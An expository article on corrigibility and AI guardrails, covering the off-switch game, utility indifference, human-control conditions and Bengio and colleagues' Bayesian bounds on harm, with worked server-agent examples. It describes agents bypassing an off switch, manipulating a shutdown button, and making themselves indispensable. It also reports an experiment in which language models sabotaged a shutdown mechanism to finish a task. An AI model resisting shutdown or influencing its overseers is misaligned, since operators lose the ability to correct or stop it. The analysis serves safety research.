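Disagreement between related answers can still be a useful warning sign. Xu and colleagues scored each fact by how often a model correctly answered questions about it and about related facts. Under pressure from other agents, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. However, the score counts correct answers rather than consistent ones, so engineers can compute it only where they already know the truth. They could use it to check what a monitor knows about backups and file systems, but not its estimate for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

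## Will an agent with conflicting credences still accept being switched off?

If a monitor with contradictory credences approves a harmful script, people can still switch off the agent that runs the script. This safeguard may also fail if the agent's own credences conflict, because the agent uses them to decide whether to let anyone stop it. An agent is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The off-switch game is the best-known attempt to prove that a rational agent would choose to be corrigible, but a contradiction in the agent's credences can break one step of the proof.

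### The three options

In the off-switch game, as in other assistance games, the robot wants only to maximise the human's utility and has to learn what she wants from what she does. Suppose the robot is the company's server agent, and it is considering moving the customer files to a new machine. Let U be the number of hours of work that the move would save an engineer, which is negative if it would cause her more trouble than it is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot three options, with these payoffs:

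| The robot's choice | If the engineer would allow the move | If she would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing her off switch | U | U |
| Tell her the plan and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational engineer allows the move unless U is negative. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.7 that she would allow it. It expects the move to save her 8 hours if she would allow it and to lose her 4 hours if she would stop it. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4 hours. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6 hours, so the robot waits.

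The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the engineer lets the robot proceed when the move is worth U to her. In the example, Δ is 5.6 − 4.4 = 1.2 hours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem is that if she is rational,

Δ = min{P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0]}.

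The first quantity in the brackets is the expected benefit of the moves she would allow (5.6 hours), and the second is the expected loss from those she would stop (1.2 hours). Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the robot thinks the move could either help or harm.

The proof has to compare waiting with acting at once. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the value of acting at once comes directly from the law of total expectation:

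E[U] = P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0] + P(U < 0) E[U | U < 0]

Waiting keeps the first term and replaces the second, which is negative, with zero. But this argument for waiting assumes that the robot's value for acting at once is the sum of those two terms.

### Why free information can't hurt a coherent agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their result to a theorem about the value of information. L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each proved it, and Good published a short proof in 1967. As Graves (1989) puts it in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, free information never has negative expected utility for someone who learns by conditional probability. If an agent can choose an act *a* now, or observe a result *e* first and then choose, the theorem is

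max E[U(a)] ≤ Σ P(e) max E[U(a) | e],

where each maximum is over the available acts and the sum is over the possible results.

Let *b* be the act that looks best before the observation. By the law of total expectation, its expected value beforehand equals the average of its expected values after each possible result. The agent can still choose *b* after any result, so its best choice then is worth at least as much as *b*. Averaging over the results shows that observing first is worth at least as much as choosing *b* immediately, which is the theorem.

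In the off-switch game, the robot observes the engineer's decision, which reveals whether U is negative. She makes the choice the robot would make if it knew. Without this information, the robot would move the files for an expected gain of 4.4 hours. With it, the robot avoids a 4-hour loss in 30% of cases, which accounts for the 1.2 hours gained by waiting. If her decision were random, it would carry no information about U, and waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

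The proof relies on coherence when it equates the present value of *b* with the average of its later values. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) derives this equality from the martingale property, so an agent that violates the property may expect free information to make it worse off.

The theorem also requires dynamic consistency, which means roughly that the agent will later carry out the plan it now thinks best, and independence between the agent's acts and the state of the world (*Learning the Value of Value Learning*, 2025). The guarantee can fail in games, where other players may react to what the agent knows. Good's conclusion is false without such conditions, as Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

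### A contradiction that breaks deference

Now suppose the robot's credences conflict. It still has a credence of 0.7 that the engineer would allow the move, and still expects to save 8 hours if she does, so waiting for her is worth 5.6 hours. But it values acting at once by a quick overall estimate, perhaps from how similar jobs have gone, and gets 7 hours. It therefore bypasses her.

The robot also expects her to lose 4 hours if it makes a move she would have stopped. Its figures therefore imply that acting at once is worth 4.4 hours, which is 1.2 hours less than waiting. The robot's beliefs support both acting at once and waiting, so its choice depends on which calculation it uses.

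When both values of acting at once are positive, the robot waits only if

stated value − implied value < Δ.

Here the gap is 7 − 4.4 = 2.6 hours, which is more than Δ (1.2 hours). If the stated value had been 5 hours, the gap would have been only 0.6 hours, and the robot would have waited. If the stated value is lower than the implied one, the contradiction makes the robot more willing to wait. Incoherence therefore doesn't always weaken deference, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will defer.

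We can also express the gap as a contradiction about a single probability. With a gain of 8 hours and a loss of 4, acting at once would be worth 7 hours if the chance of approval were about 92%. It would match the value of waiting, 5.6 hours, if the chance were 80%. So if the robot uses 70% to evaluate waiting but more than 80% to evaluate acting, it will bypass the engineer. In general, if the gain is G and the loss is L, the robot can tolerate a contradiction of up to

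(credence that she would object) × L / (G + L).

With these stakes, the robot can tolerate a contradiction of up to a third of its credence that she would object. If it is 98% sure of her approval, that is only 0.7 percentage points. The most coherent model in Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average contradiction of 1.5 points, though this was measured on stated probabilities between 10% and 90%. The theorem applies equally to confident and unsure robots, but a confident robot has almost no margin for contradictions.

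Designers could widen the margin by making the robot less sure of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The direction of the contradiction matters too. If a robot making a quick estimate overlooks some of the ways a job can go wrong, as people did in Tversky and Koehler's work, it will overvalue acting at once, and that error makes it bypass people. Testing this would require watching what agents do, since the probabilities they state may not guide their actions.

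Treating the robot's conflicting values as a range doesn't rescue the theorem. If acting at once is worth somewhere between 4.4 and 7 hours, then waiting, at 5.6, is neither clearly better nor clearly worse. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

A better repair is to make the robot calculate the value of acting at once from the same figures it uses for waiting. Waiting then can't score lower than acting at once, even if the 0.7 and the 8 hours contradict everything else the robot believes, because both calculations use them. The theorem therefore needs only a few of the robot's numbers to agree with one another. But the robot has to choose by comparing these values, and a network trained to pick actions directly may not calculate them.

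### Paying an agent not to mind

Utility indifference is meant to keep an agent from caring whether anyone stops it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against humanity. An AI that placed equal value on exploding and not exploding would have no reason to seize the detonator. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to a shutdown button.

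In their model, the agent takes an action *a*, sees whether its programmers press the button, and then takes a final action. If they don't press it, the agent receives its normal utility, N. If they do, it receives a utility for shutting down properly, S, plus a compensation f(a):

f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a]

Suppose the server agent expects 10 hours of value if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. The compensation adds 8 in the second case, so the agent expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up any of its normal utility just to change the probability that somebody presses the button.

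This proof also uses one set of expectations throughout. Suppose the agent calculates its compensation from the figure of 10 hours but values continuing at 12 when it chooses an action. It then expects to lose 2 hours if somebody presses the button. Sending the engineer a reassuring message that lowers the chance of a press from 10% to 5% is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 hours, or six minutes. If it values continuing at 9 hours instead, it would rather have someone press the button, and raising the chance by five percentage points is worth three minutes.

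In the off-switch game, Δ can offset a small contradiction. Indifference has no such margin, so any gap gives the agent some reason to influence the button. Whether it acts on that reason depends on how difficult the button is to influence. Soares and colleagues note that approximate compensation may be enough while manipulation is difficult, but must become more exact as manipulation gets easier.

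A simulation by Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how exact the balance has to be. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button to end petrol production. They will do this after six time steps, but the agent can sacrifice some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Once they have pressed it, only electric cars are worth making. In these runs, Holtman set the reward for them in advance:

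| Points per electric car after the press | What the agent does | When people press the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Lobbies for delay | After step 9 |
| 2.0 | Doesn't lobby | After step 6 |
| 2.5 | Lobbies for an earlier press | After step 5 |

In Holtman's solution, the agent computes the balance itself when people press the button. Holtman proves that this works in a large class of simulated worlds. But the simulated agent predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of its world, so its predictions can't conflict.

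Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, address the case where the agent's model of the world is wrong. The compensation must then be calculated from the agent's own probabilities instead of the true ones. A badly mistaken agent can therefore still be indifferent, as long as the compensation uses the same mistaken probabilities as its decisions. If the agent's probabilities conflict, there is no single probability to use. Armstrong suggested tying indifference to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. That would fix the probability of the event, but the agent could still have conflicting estimates of each outcome's value.

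Indifference has other problems that perfect coherence wouldn't solve. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press is based on 10 points, and the agent expects 10 either way. Such an agent also won't give up any points to make sure that machines it builds obey a shutdown command. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a newer method that avoids several of these problems, but it relies on the AI's conditional predictions, so conflicting predictions could presumably disrupt it too.

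### Coherent agents that refuse to stop

Eliminating contradictions wouldn't make every robot defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed an assistance game in which a programming error is enough to prevent it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.)

A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ points to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only she knows which. The action therefore gains her 2 points or loses her 50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes that the action is worth 2 or 54 points. It updates its credences properly, but the action is good for her under every hypothesis it considers. It also assumes that she occasionally makes mistakes, so it interprets her order to stop as a mistake and carries on.

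In 5% of games, the error coincides with θ = 1 and she loses 50 points, which lowers her average result by 2.5 points. Since she can never gain more than 2 points, she loses on average however she plays.

In the off-switch game, the faulty robot assigns zero credence to U being negative. Δ is then zero if the human never errs, and negative if she sometimes stops the robot by mistake. An auditor could find the contradictory server robot's fault by comparing its two figures, 7 hours and 4.4 hours, but Carey's robot would pass every test of coherence. To find the sign error, someone has to compare the robot's beliefs with what people want.

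A coherent robot with accurate beliefs may also refuse to defer if the human is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. Suppose the engineer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether or not the move would help her. By Wängberg and colleagues' formula, waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 8 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 4 = 4.92 hours. The robot still waits, but waiting is now worth only 0.52 hours more than acting at once, down from 1.2. If she were wrong more than about 18% of the time, the robot would act without waiting for her decision.

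The more often she makes mistakes, the smaller the contradiction needed for the robot to bypass her. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the robot will bypass her if its stated value of acting exceeds the implied value by 0.52 hours. That gap corresponds to a contradiction of about four percentage points in the chance that the move is good for her.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that it is unrealistic for Wängberg and colleagues to represent an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option. They instead model a person who reasons well within limits. They prove that to stay under such a person's supervision, a robot must explicitly represent its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than make only a single best guess.

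Private information can produce the same result even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the robot knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

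| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, a human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and stops it, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and lets it proceed. The overall average is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the robot runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for version 2.0, because the four outcomes are then 3, −1, 0 and 5.

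Here the robot bypasses the human because that helps her. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring to the human is among the best strategies if she knows everything relevant that the robot knows. But if she lacks some of that information, giving her only part of it can make the robot defer less. A company therefore can't assume that more detailed reports from its server agent will make the agent easier to stop.

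### What keeps a human in control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from what the agent does instead of what it believes. They give three conditions that together ensure that a person doesn't lose, on average, by using the agent:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks it to, and so does anything it has built.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for a shutdown whenever her information implies that it would be better than letting the agent continue.
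- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average, so the agent hasn't made itself indispensable.

The proof goes case by case through what the human might observe. If her information favours shutting the agent down, she asks it to shut down and it complies. Otherwise, letting it continue is at least as good as shutting it down. On average, she therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that this isn't a loss.

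The averages in this argument use the actual probabilities of events, so the argument holds however contradictory the agent's credences are. Carey and Everitt stress that their definition doesn't require the agent to maximise utility, and that people can test whether an agent meets it without looking inside the agent.

The hard part is building an agent that meets the conditions. Carey and Everitt examine what three existing methods would need. One, causal indifference, makes the agent prepare for a shutdown order but ignore its own influence on whether the order comes.

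| Method | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Utility indifference | An agent that plans as if nobody will stop it still leaves the human vigilant and can still obey her. Every instruction has some chance of coming, and a shutdown is harmless whatever the agent has done. |
| Causal indifference | With a large enough penalty for disobedience, the best plan leaves the human vigilant and a shutdown harmless. At least one obedient plan exists. |
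| Assistance games | The agent can work out what the human wants, sees everything she sees and controls its own shutdown. She never asks for an unnecessary one. |

All three methods look for the plan with the highest expected value, so they assume that each plan has only one expected value. The known methods of achieving control therefore rely on coherence, although the definition of control does not require it. An agent with conflicting expectations might choose a plan that leaves the human less vigilant because one of its calculations ranks that plan highest.

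Carey and Everitt also propose turning the three conditions into constraints the agent must satisfy before it pursues any other goal. But vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the human. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who could specify this correctly could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

### Training deference or building it in

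Developers could avoid these calculations by training an agent to stop when people tell it to. A trained habit of stopping doesn't require the agent to have coherent credences or to think that stopping is worthwhile.

The developers would give up the theorem and have to rely on tests. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which several 2025 language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The researchers also tried putting the instruction to allow the shutdown in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over a user's instructions. Most models then resisted more often than when the instruction came from the user. Newer models may behave better, but the experiment shows that plainly telling a model to allow a shutdown isn't always enough.

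A robot that always defers also gives up some of its judgement. A robot in an assistance game waits for the human's decision because that decision is informative, so a self-driving car would have a reason to ignore a toddler who pressed the off button. A car that always obeys would stop in traffic.

An obedient agent may still try to influence whether anyone orders it to shut down. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent gains from making human intervention less likely if it considers its goal settled and sees no value in correction. It can do this without disobeying, for instance by making itself indispensable or influencing its overseers. Training that rewards only obedience leaves this incentive in place, so Carey and Everitt's other two conditions could still fail.

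Carey prefers a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. With this module, the human in the game with the sign error can choose a safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. She gains 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, so she averages 0.9 points instead of a loss.

This works only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the module operates. When Carey gave the faulty robot a way to avoid them, the robot took it, and the human again lost on average. Carey concludes that the module must be able to override the robot's actions, that the robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and that the robot should have a small incentive to keep it. These conditions should hold even if the robot's prior and reward function are wrong.

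Engineers could verify the override without knowing the robot's credences, but the robot's incentives depend on what it expects. In one of Carey's examples, compensation makes the robot almost indifferent to the module, so a trivial gain or loss from avoiding it determines whether the robot does so. A robot with conflicting estimates could easily mistake one for the other.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that where nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation should require safeguards that don't need its cooperation, such as permissions that limit what it can do before anyone has to stop it. For the server agent, the company could keep the backup passwords on a separate system and let an engineer cut off the agent's access from there. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's credences, but it covers only the routes the engineers have thought to close. Holtman warns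 that an advanced agent with an internet connection could build or take control of new ways to act.

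## Does a limit on the probability of harm hold when the estimates conflict?

A guardrail works whether or not the agent would accept being stopped, but its estimates of harm must not be too low. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) proves two bounds that address this requirement, both for a monitor that updates exactly by Bayes' rule.

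### The most cautious plausible theory

The monitor has a list of theories. Each theory gives a probability to everything the monitor might observe, and to harm from any action the agent might propose. A theory's posterior, or weight, is proportional to its prior times the probability it gave to what the monitor has observed.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. The most alarming opinion can't understate the danger, but a large committee will nearly always include someone who expects a disaster. The guardrail therefore leaves out implausible theories and uses the highest estimate of harm among the rest.

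Suppose the server agent proposes a script that deletes old files, and the monitor has four theories about it:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs: it deletes only old logs | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Reports: it also deletes some old reports | 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Database: it may reach the customer database | 0.08 | 30% | 2.4% |
| Backup: it may reach the database and the backup | 0.02 | 50% | 1.0% |

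The last column adds up to 3.55%, which is the monitor's ordinary credence that the script will do harm. A guardrail that compared this average with a limit of 1% would block the script.

### Two bounds on the probability of harm

The simpler bound, Proposition 3.3, applies when observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. The cautious theory is then the one with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. In the table, this is the database theory, so the estimate is 30%. If the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and no two theories make identical predictions, then after enough observations the true probability of harm never exceeds the estimate.

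The proof first shows that the true theory eventually has the largest weight. After that,

true weight × cautious estimate ≥ cautious theory's weight × cautious estimate ≥ true weight × true probability of harm.

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has a larger weight than the true one, and the right-hand inequality holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by the true theory's weight gives the result. This part of the argument does not require the weights to add up to 1.

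Coherence matters earlier, when the true theory has to become the most probable one, though this can still happen despite some errors. If a monitor with a finite list of theories made every update only half as large as it should be, as some language models roughly do, the true theory would still become the most probable, but it would need about twice as many observations. A steady bias towards one false theory could prevent this from ever happening.

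The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so a company wouldn't know when its protection had begun. The company's observations also wouldn't be independent, because an agent's actions affect what the monitor records later.

Proposition 4.5 drops the requirement of independence. It ranks the theories by weight, and a theory passes the test if

its weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it).

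The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories that pass. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that this estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, at any step or for any action. The true theory must still be on the list, but theories may now make identical predictions.

Let α be 0.1, the true theory's prior 0.5 and δ 0.25. This is allowed because α is less than 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The logs and reports theories pass easily. The database theory needs a weight of 0.1 × (0.70 + 0.20 + 0.08) = 0.098 but has only 0.08, and the backup theory needs 0.1 but has only 0.02. Both are excluded, so the estimate is 0.4% and the guardrail lets the script run.

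This supposedly cautious estimate is far below the ordinary average of 3.55%, because it leaves out the two theories that predict most of the harm. The theorem permits this because its guarantee may fail up to 25% of the time when δ is 0.25. To reduce that to 1%, the designers would have to set α below 0.005. All four theories would then be included, and the estimate would be 50%. A real monitor would have many more theories, so the true one would have a much smaller prior. If that prior were one in a million, a 99% guarantee would require α to be below one in 100 million, and the guardrail would have to consider some extremely unlikely theories.

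Even a coherent monitor has no guarantee if the true theory is not among those it considers. Suppose harm occurs half the time, but the monitor's only theories put its probability at 40% and 60%. Bengio and colleagues show that the weights on the two theories then swing back and forth forever, with each theory repeatedly coming close to certainty. Whenever the 40% theory is close to certainty, the 60% theory fails the test, and the monitor's estimate of harm is too low.

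### The step that needs exact updating

The general bound depends on the true theory keeping enough weight to pass the test. Let w be its weight, p(z) the probability it gives to an observation z, and m(z) the average probability that all the theories give to z, counting each in proportion to its weight. Bayes' rule changes w to w × p(z) / m(z), so 1/w becomes m(z) / (w × p(z)). Since the true theory's probabilities are correct, the average of this new value is

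Σ p(z) × m(z) / (w × p(z)) = Σ m(z) / w = 1/w,

summed over every possible observation. So 1/w doesn't rise on average. The p(z) terms cancel only if the monitor applies Bayes' rule exactly. The values of m(z) add up to 1 only if the weights do, and if each theory's predictions do too.

For example, suppose the true theory gives a 20% chance of a warning in the server log and its only rival gives 80%. Each starts with a weight of 0.5, so 1/w is 2, where w is the true theory's weight. A warning lowers w to 0.2 and raises 1/w to 5. If there is no warning, w rises to 0.8 and 1/w falls to 1.25. Under the true theory's probabilities, the average of 1/w is still 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. But if the monitor overreacts to a warning and lowers w to 0.16, 1/w rises to 6.25 and the average becomes 2.25.

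Ville's inequality limits the chance that a quantity that is never negative and doesn't rise on average will ever become very large. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains the inequality in terms of betting. A gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and never goes into debt has at most a 25% chance of ever reaching $4. Similarly, the true theory's weight has at most a 25% chance of ever falling to a quarter of its prior, which is 0.125 in the example. The weights never add up to more than 1, so a theory whose weight stays above 0.125 always passes a test with an α of 0.1.

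The inequality is usually close to exact, so it leaves little room for error. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) extends it to quantities that can rise slightly on average at each step, and the bound then grows as those rises compound. Suppose the monitor gives the true theory slightly too little credit for each observation, so that 1/w can rise by an average of 1% per update. The bound on the chance of failure grows from 25% to 100% after 140 updates, which is less than a day and a half if the monitor updates after each of 100 scripts a day. With an average rise of 0.01%, it would take about 14,000 updates. The true theory may well still pass the test after that, but the proof no longer gives any assurance of it.

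Exact updating also protects against an agent that tampers with the evidence. Suppose one theory defines harm as damage that occurs, and another as damage that the log *records*. As long as the log works, both theories make the same predictions, so their relative weight stays the same. If α is small enough, both probably pass the test. If the theory about actual damage also counts disabling the log as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to disable it. Approximate updating could remove this protection while the log still works.

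### How one wrong weight changes the decision

If the monitor reports the database theory's weight as 0.11 instead of 0.08, the four weights add up to 1.03, so they are incoherent. The database theory now passes because its weight exceeds the threshold of 0.1 × (0.70 + 0.20 + 0.11) = 0.101. This error of three percentage points raises the estimate from 0.4% to 30%, and the guardrail blocks a script it would otherwise have allowed.

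Dividing every weight by 1.03 would make the weights coherent again but wouldn't change the decision, because the test depends only on their ratios. Checking that the weights add up to 1 can reveal an error that rescaling doesn't correct.

An error in the other direction hides a danger. Suppose the correct weights are 0.68, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.02. The database theory, at 0.13, passes, so the estimate should be 30%. If the monitor reports the theory's weight as 0.08, the theory falls below the 0.093 it needs to pass, the estimate drops to 0.4%, and the script runs. Without the error, the theorem would have applied even if the database theory were true, because 0.13 is above the 0.125 that the proof relies on.

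The designers could replace the relative test with a fixed cut-off and include every theory whose weight might be as high as α. If they knew that the monitor never understated a weight by more than five percentage points, they would treat the reported 0.08 as 0.13 and include the database theory. These upper limits are incoherent because they add up to more than 1, but the true theory is still included whenever its correct weight is at least α. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) makes a similar repair to a statistical test. The test's guarantee fails if an estimated scaling factor is too low. Using an upper bound on the factor restores the guarantee, but evidence then accumulates more slowly. Using upper limits in a guardrail makes it block more harmless scripts.

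Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that avoids the sudden jump. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, then divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. With the correct weights, the bound is 0.13 × 30% / 0.125 = 31.2%. If the monitor's weight for the database theory is too low, at 0.08, the bound falls only to 19.2%, and the guardrail still blocks the script. But the division makes the bound useless when the prior is small. With a prior of one in 1,000 and a δ of 1%, every product is multiplied by 100,000, so nearly any action would exceed the limit.

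Each theory's probability of harm may also depend on the question's wording. Using the highest answer would be safer, but only for the questions someone thought to ask.

### Testing the guardrail in a game

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in 10,000 episodes of a simple game. In each episode, an agent chose among 10 actions up to 25 times. Every action had a random set of features, and a hidden list of 10 yes-or-no entries determined which features earned a reward. The reward also included some random noise. If an action's reward exceeded a threshold, the game "exploded" and the episode ended. The most rewarding actions were therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

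The value of α had a large effect on the general guardrail. When it was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and many episodes ended in explosions. The agent earned more by taking these risks, but with a 10% limit on the probability of harm, explosions eventually came so early that its rewards started to fall. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the ordinary average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

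To compare the estimates with the true probabilities, the researchers ran a separate 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose at random and nothing stopped it. For large values of α, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. That guarantee was easy to exceed because the hidden list had 1,024 possible versions, all equally likely at the start, which means the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.

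Despite this good average, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. The estimates that were high enough were mostly for safer actions, so an engineer who checked only how often the estimates were high enough would miss the problem. One likely reason for it is that a high α leaves only the leading theories, which tend to make an unusually dangerous action look more ordinary when they are wrong about it.

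The experiment used few enough theories that a computer could calculate every weight exactly, so these underestimates came from a coherent monitor. It doesn't show how the guardrail would perform with a neural network's approximate weights.

### Harm that adds up over many steps

One guardrail in the experiment used the true probability of harm instead of an estimate. It still allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because the limit applied to each action separately. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

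The server agent has the same problem. If 100 scripts run in a day and each has an independent 0.8% chance of doing serious damage, all of them pass a 1% limit, but the chance of serious damage that day is about 55%. These figures are consistent, and a coherent monitor that considered the scripts independent would answer 55% if asked about the whole day.

If we don't know how the scripts' risks are related, the coherent answers range from 0.8%, when all the damage would happen together, to 80%, when no two scripts could both do damage. *TRACE* (2026) uses the same upper limit, the sum of the separate probabilities, to show how small risks can accumulate over a long conversation with a language model. The accumulated risk can therefore be large even when the estimates are coherent, and the remedy is to limit the total.

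A company could set a risk budget of 5% a day and subtract each script's estimated probability of damage from it before running the script. Six scripts at 0.8% each would use 4.8%, and the guardrail would block a seventh. If every estimate is at least as high as the true probability given what has happened so far, the chance of any damage that day is at most 5%, even if the estimates are incoherent.

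If the risk estimates are too low, their errors add up across approvals. A monitor that estimates a script's risk at 0.8% for one wording and 2.5% for another could use the lower figure to approve six such scripts within a 5% budget. If the higher figure is correct, their risks add up to 15%, three times the budget.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared budget to a guardrail for language-model agents. Before each step, the guardrail samples several possible outcomes, scores the harm in each, gives extra weight to the worst ones, and checks whether the resulting figure fits within the remaining budget. In tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it cut the success rate of direct attacks from 88% to 44%, and of indirect attacks from 46% to 14%. These reductions are useful, but the budget consists of scores from written rules and a language model,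 and no theorem connects those scores with the probability of harm.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) sets its limit using the losses from complete runs, so it accounts for several moderate risks that combine into a large one. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 work on honest predictors, also distinguish a limit for each answer from a limit for everything the system does. They suggest dividing the total limit among the answers, but a developer would first have to prove how the separate risks combine.

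### Replacing the exact calculation with a network

A co-author of the original paper by Bengio and colleagues agreed, in a post introducing it, that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The paper lists six open problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to turn a description of harm into something a monitor can predict, and how to reason with partial theories when complete ones are too large to use.

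Calculating the weights is also difficult. The paper proposes training a neural network to estimate them quickly. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, without more data, so the guardrail could become safer as AI becomes more powerful. Like the theorems about logical induction, this argument concerns the long run and doesn't establish when the estimates will become accurate. The general bound is especially demanding because finding all the theories that pass the test is much harder than approximating the weights alone.

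The last open problem is how to allow for the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues proposed a safety margin in 2026. If the network's estimate is probably within 0.2 percentage points of the exact posterior, a guardrail can enforce a 1% limit by blocking everything above 0.8%. This works even if the network's answers contradict one another, as long as each is accurate enough. However, nobody has worked out how large the margin needs to be, and the argument allows larger errors on a few rare questions. An agent that writes its own requests could search for those questions, and the original paper raises the problem of making sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit such loopholes.

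## Can a predictor that is only roughly coherent be proved safe?

A safety margin around a network's estimates works only if someone knows how large the network's errors are. Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, with a safety argument meant to work without this knowledge. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network towards a Bayesian posterior, but concede that it "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". Their theorem concerns how likely training is to produce the kind of errors that would make the network dangerous, and puts no limit on the size of the network's errors.

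### From documents to probabilities

People write to persuade, to please and sometimes to deceive, and a network that learns to continue their text may pick up their aims along with their knowledge. Scientist AI's training data would therefore separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts, and nearly everything else counts as a claim. If a company's wiki states that the backup runs every night, the dataset would record only that this statement appeared on the wiki on a certain date.

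Whether the backup runs every night is then a hidden variable, a statement whose truth the predictor has to estimate. If the backup does run every night, that one fact explains the wiki page, an engineer's email about the backup, and the steady growth of the backup disk. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, hidden facts like this will usually be central to the best explanations of what people write. They also assume that the predictor will learn the intended meaning of these statements. They argue for both assumptions but leave testing them to whoever builds the system.

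The predictor takes a statement and some context, such as "this script will damage the database" and the text of the script, and returns a probability. It can answer directly, which is fast, or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements such as "the backup is out of date". The predictor estimates how likely these statements are and how likely damage would be in each case, and the system averages the results. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include that claim among the intermediate statements. This trains the predictor to judge what is true, and not only what people say.

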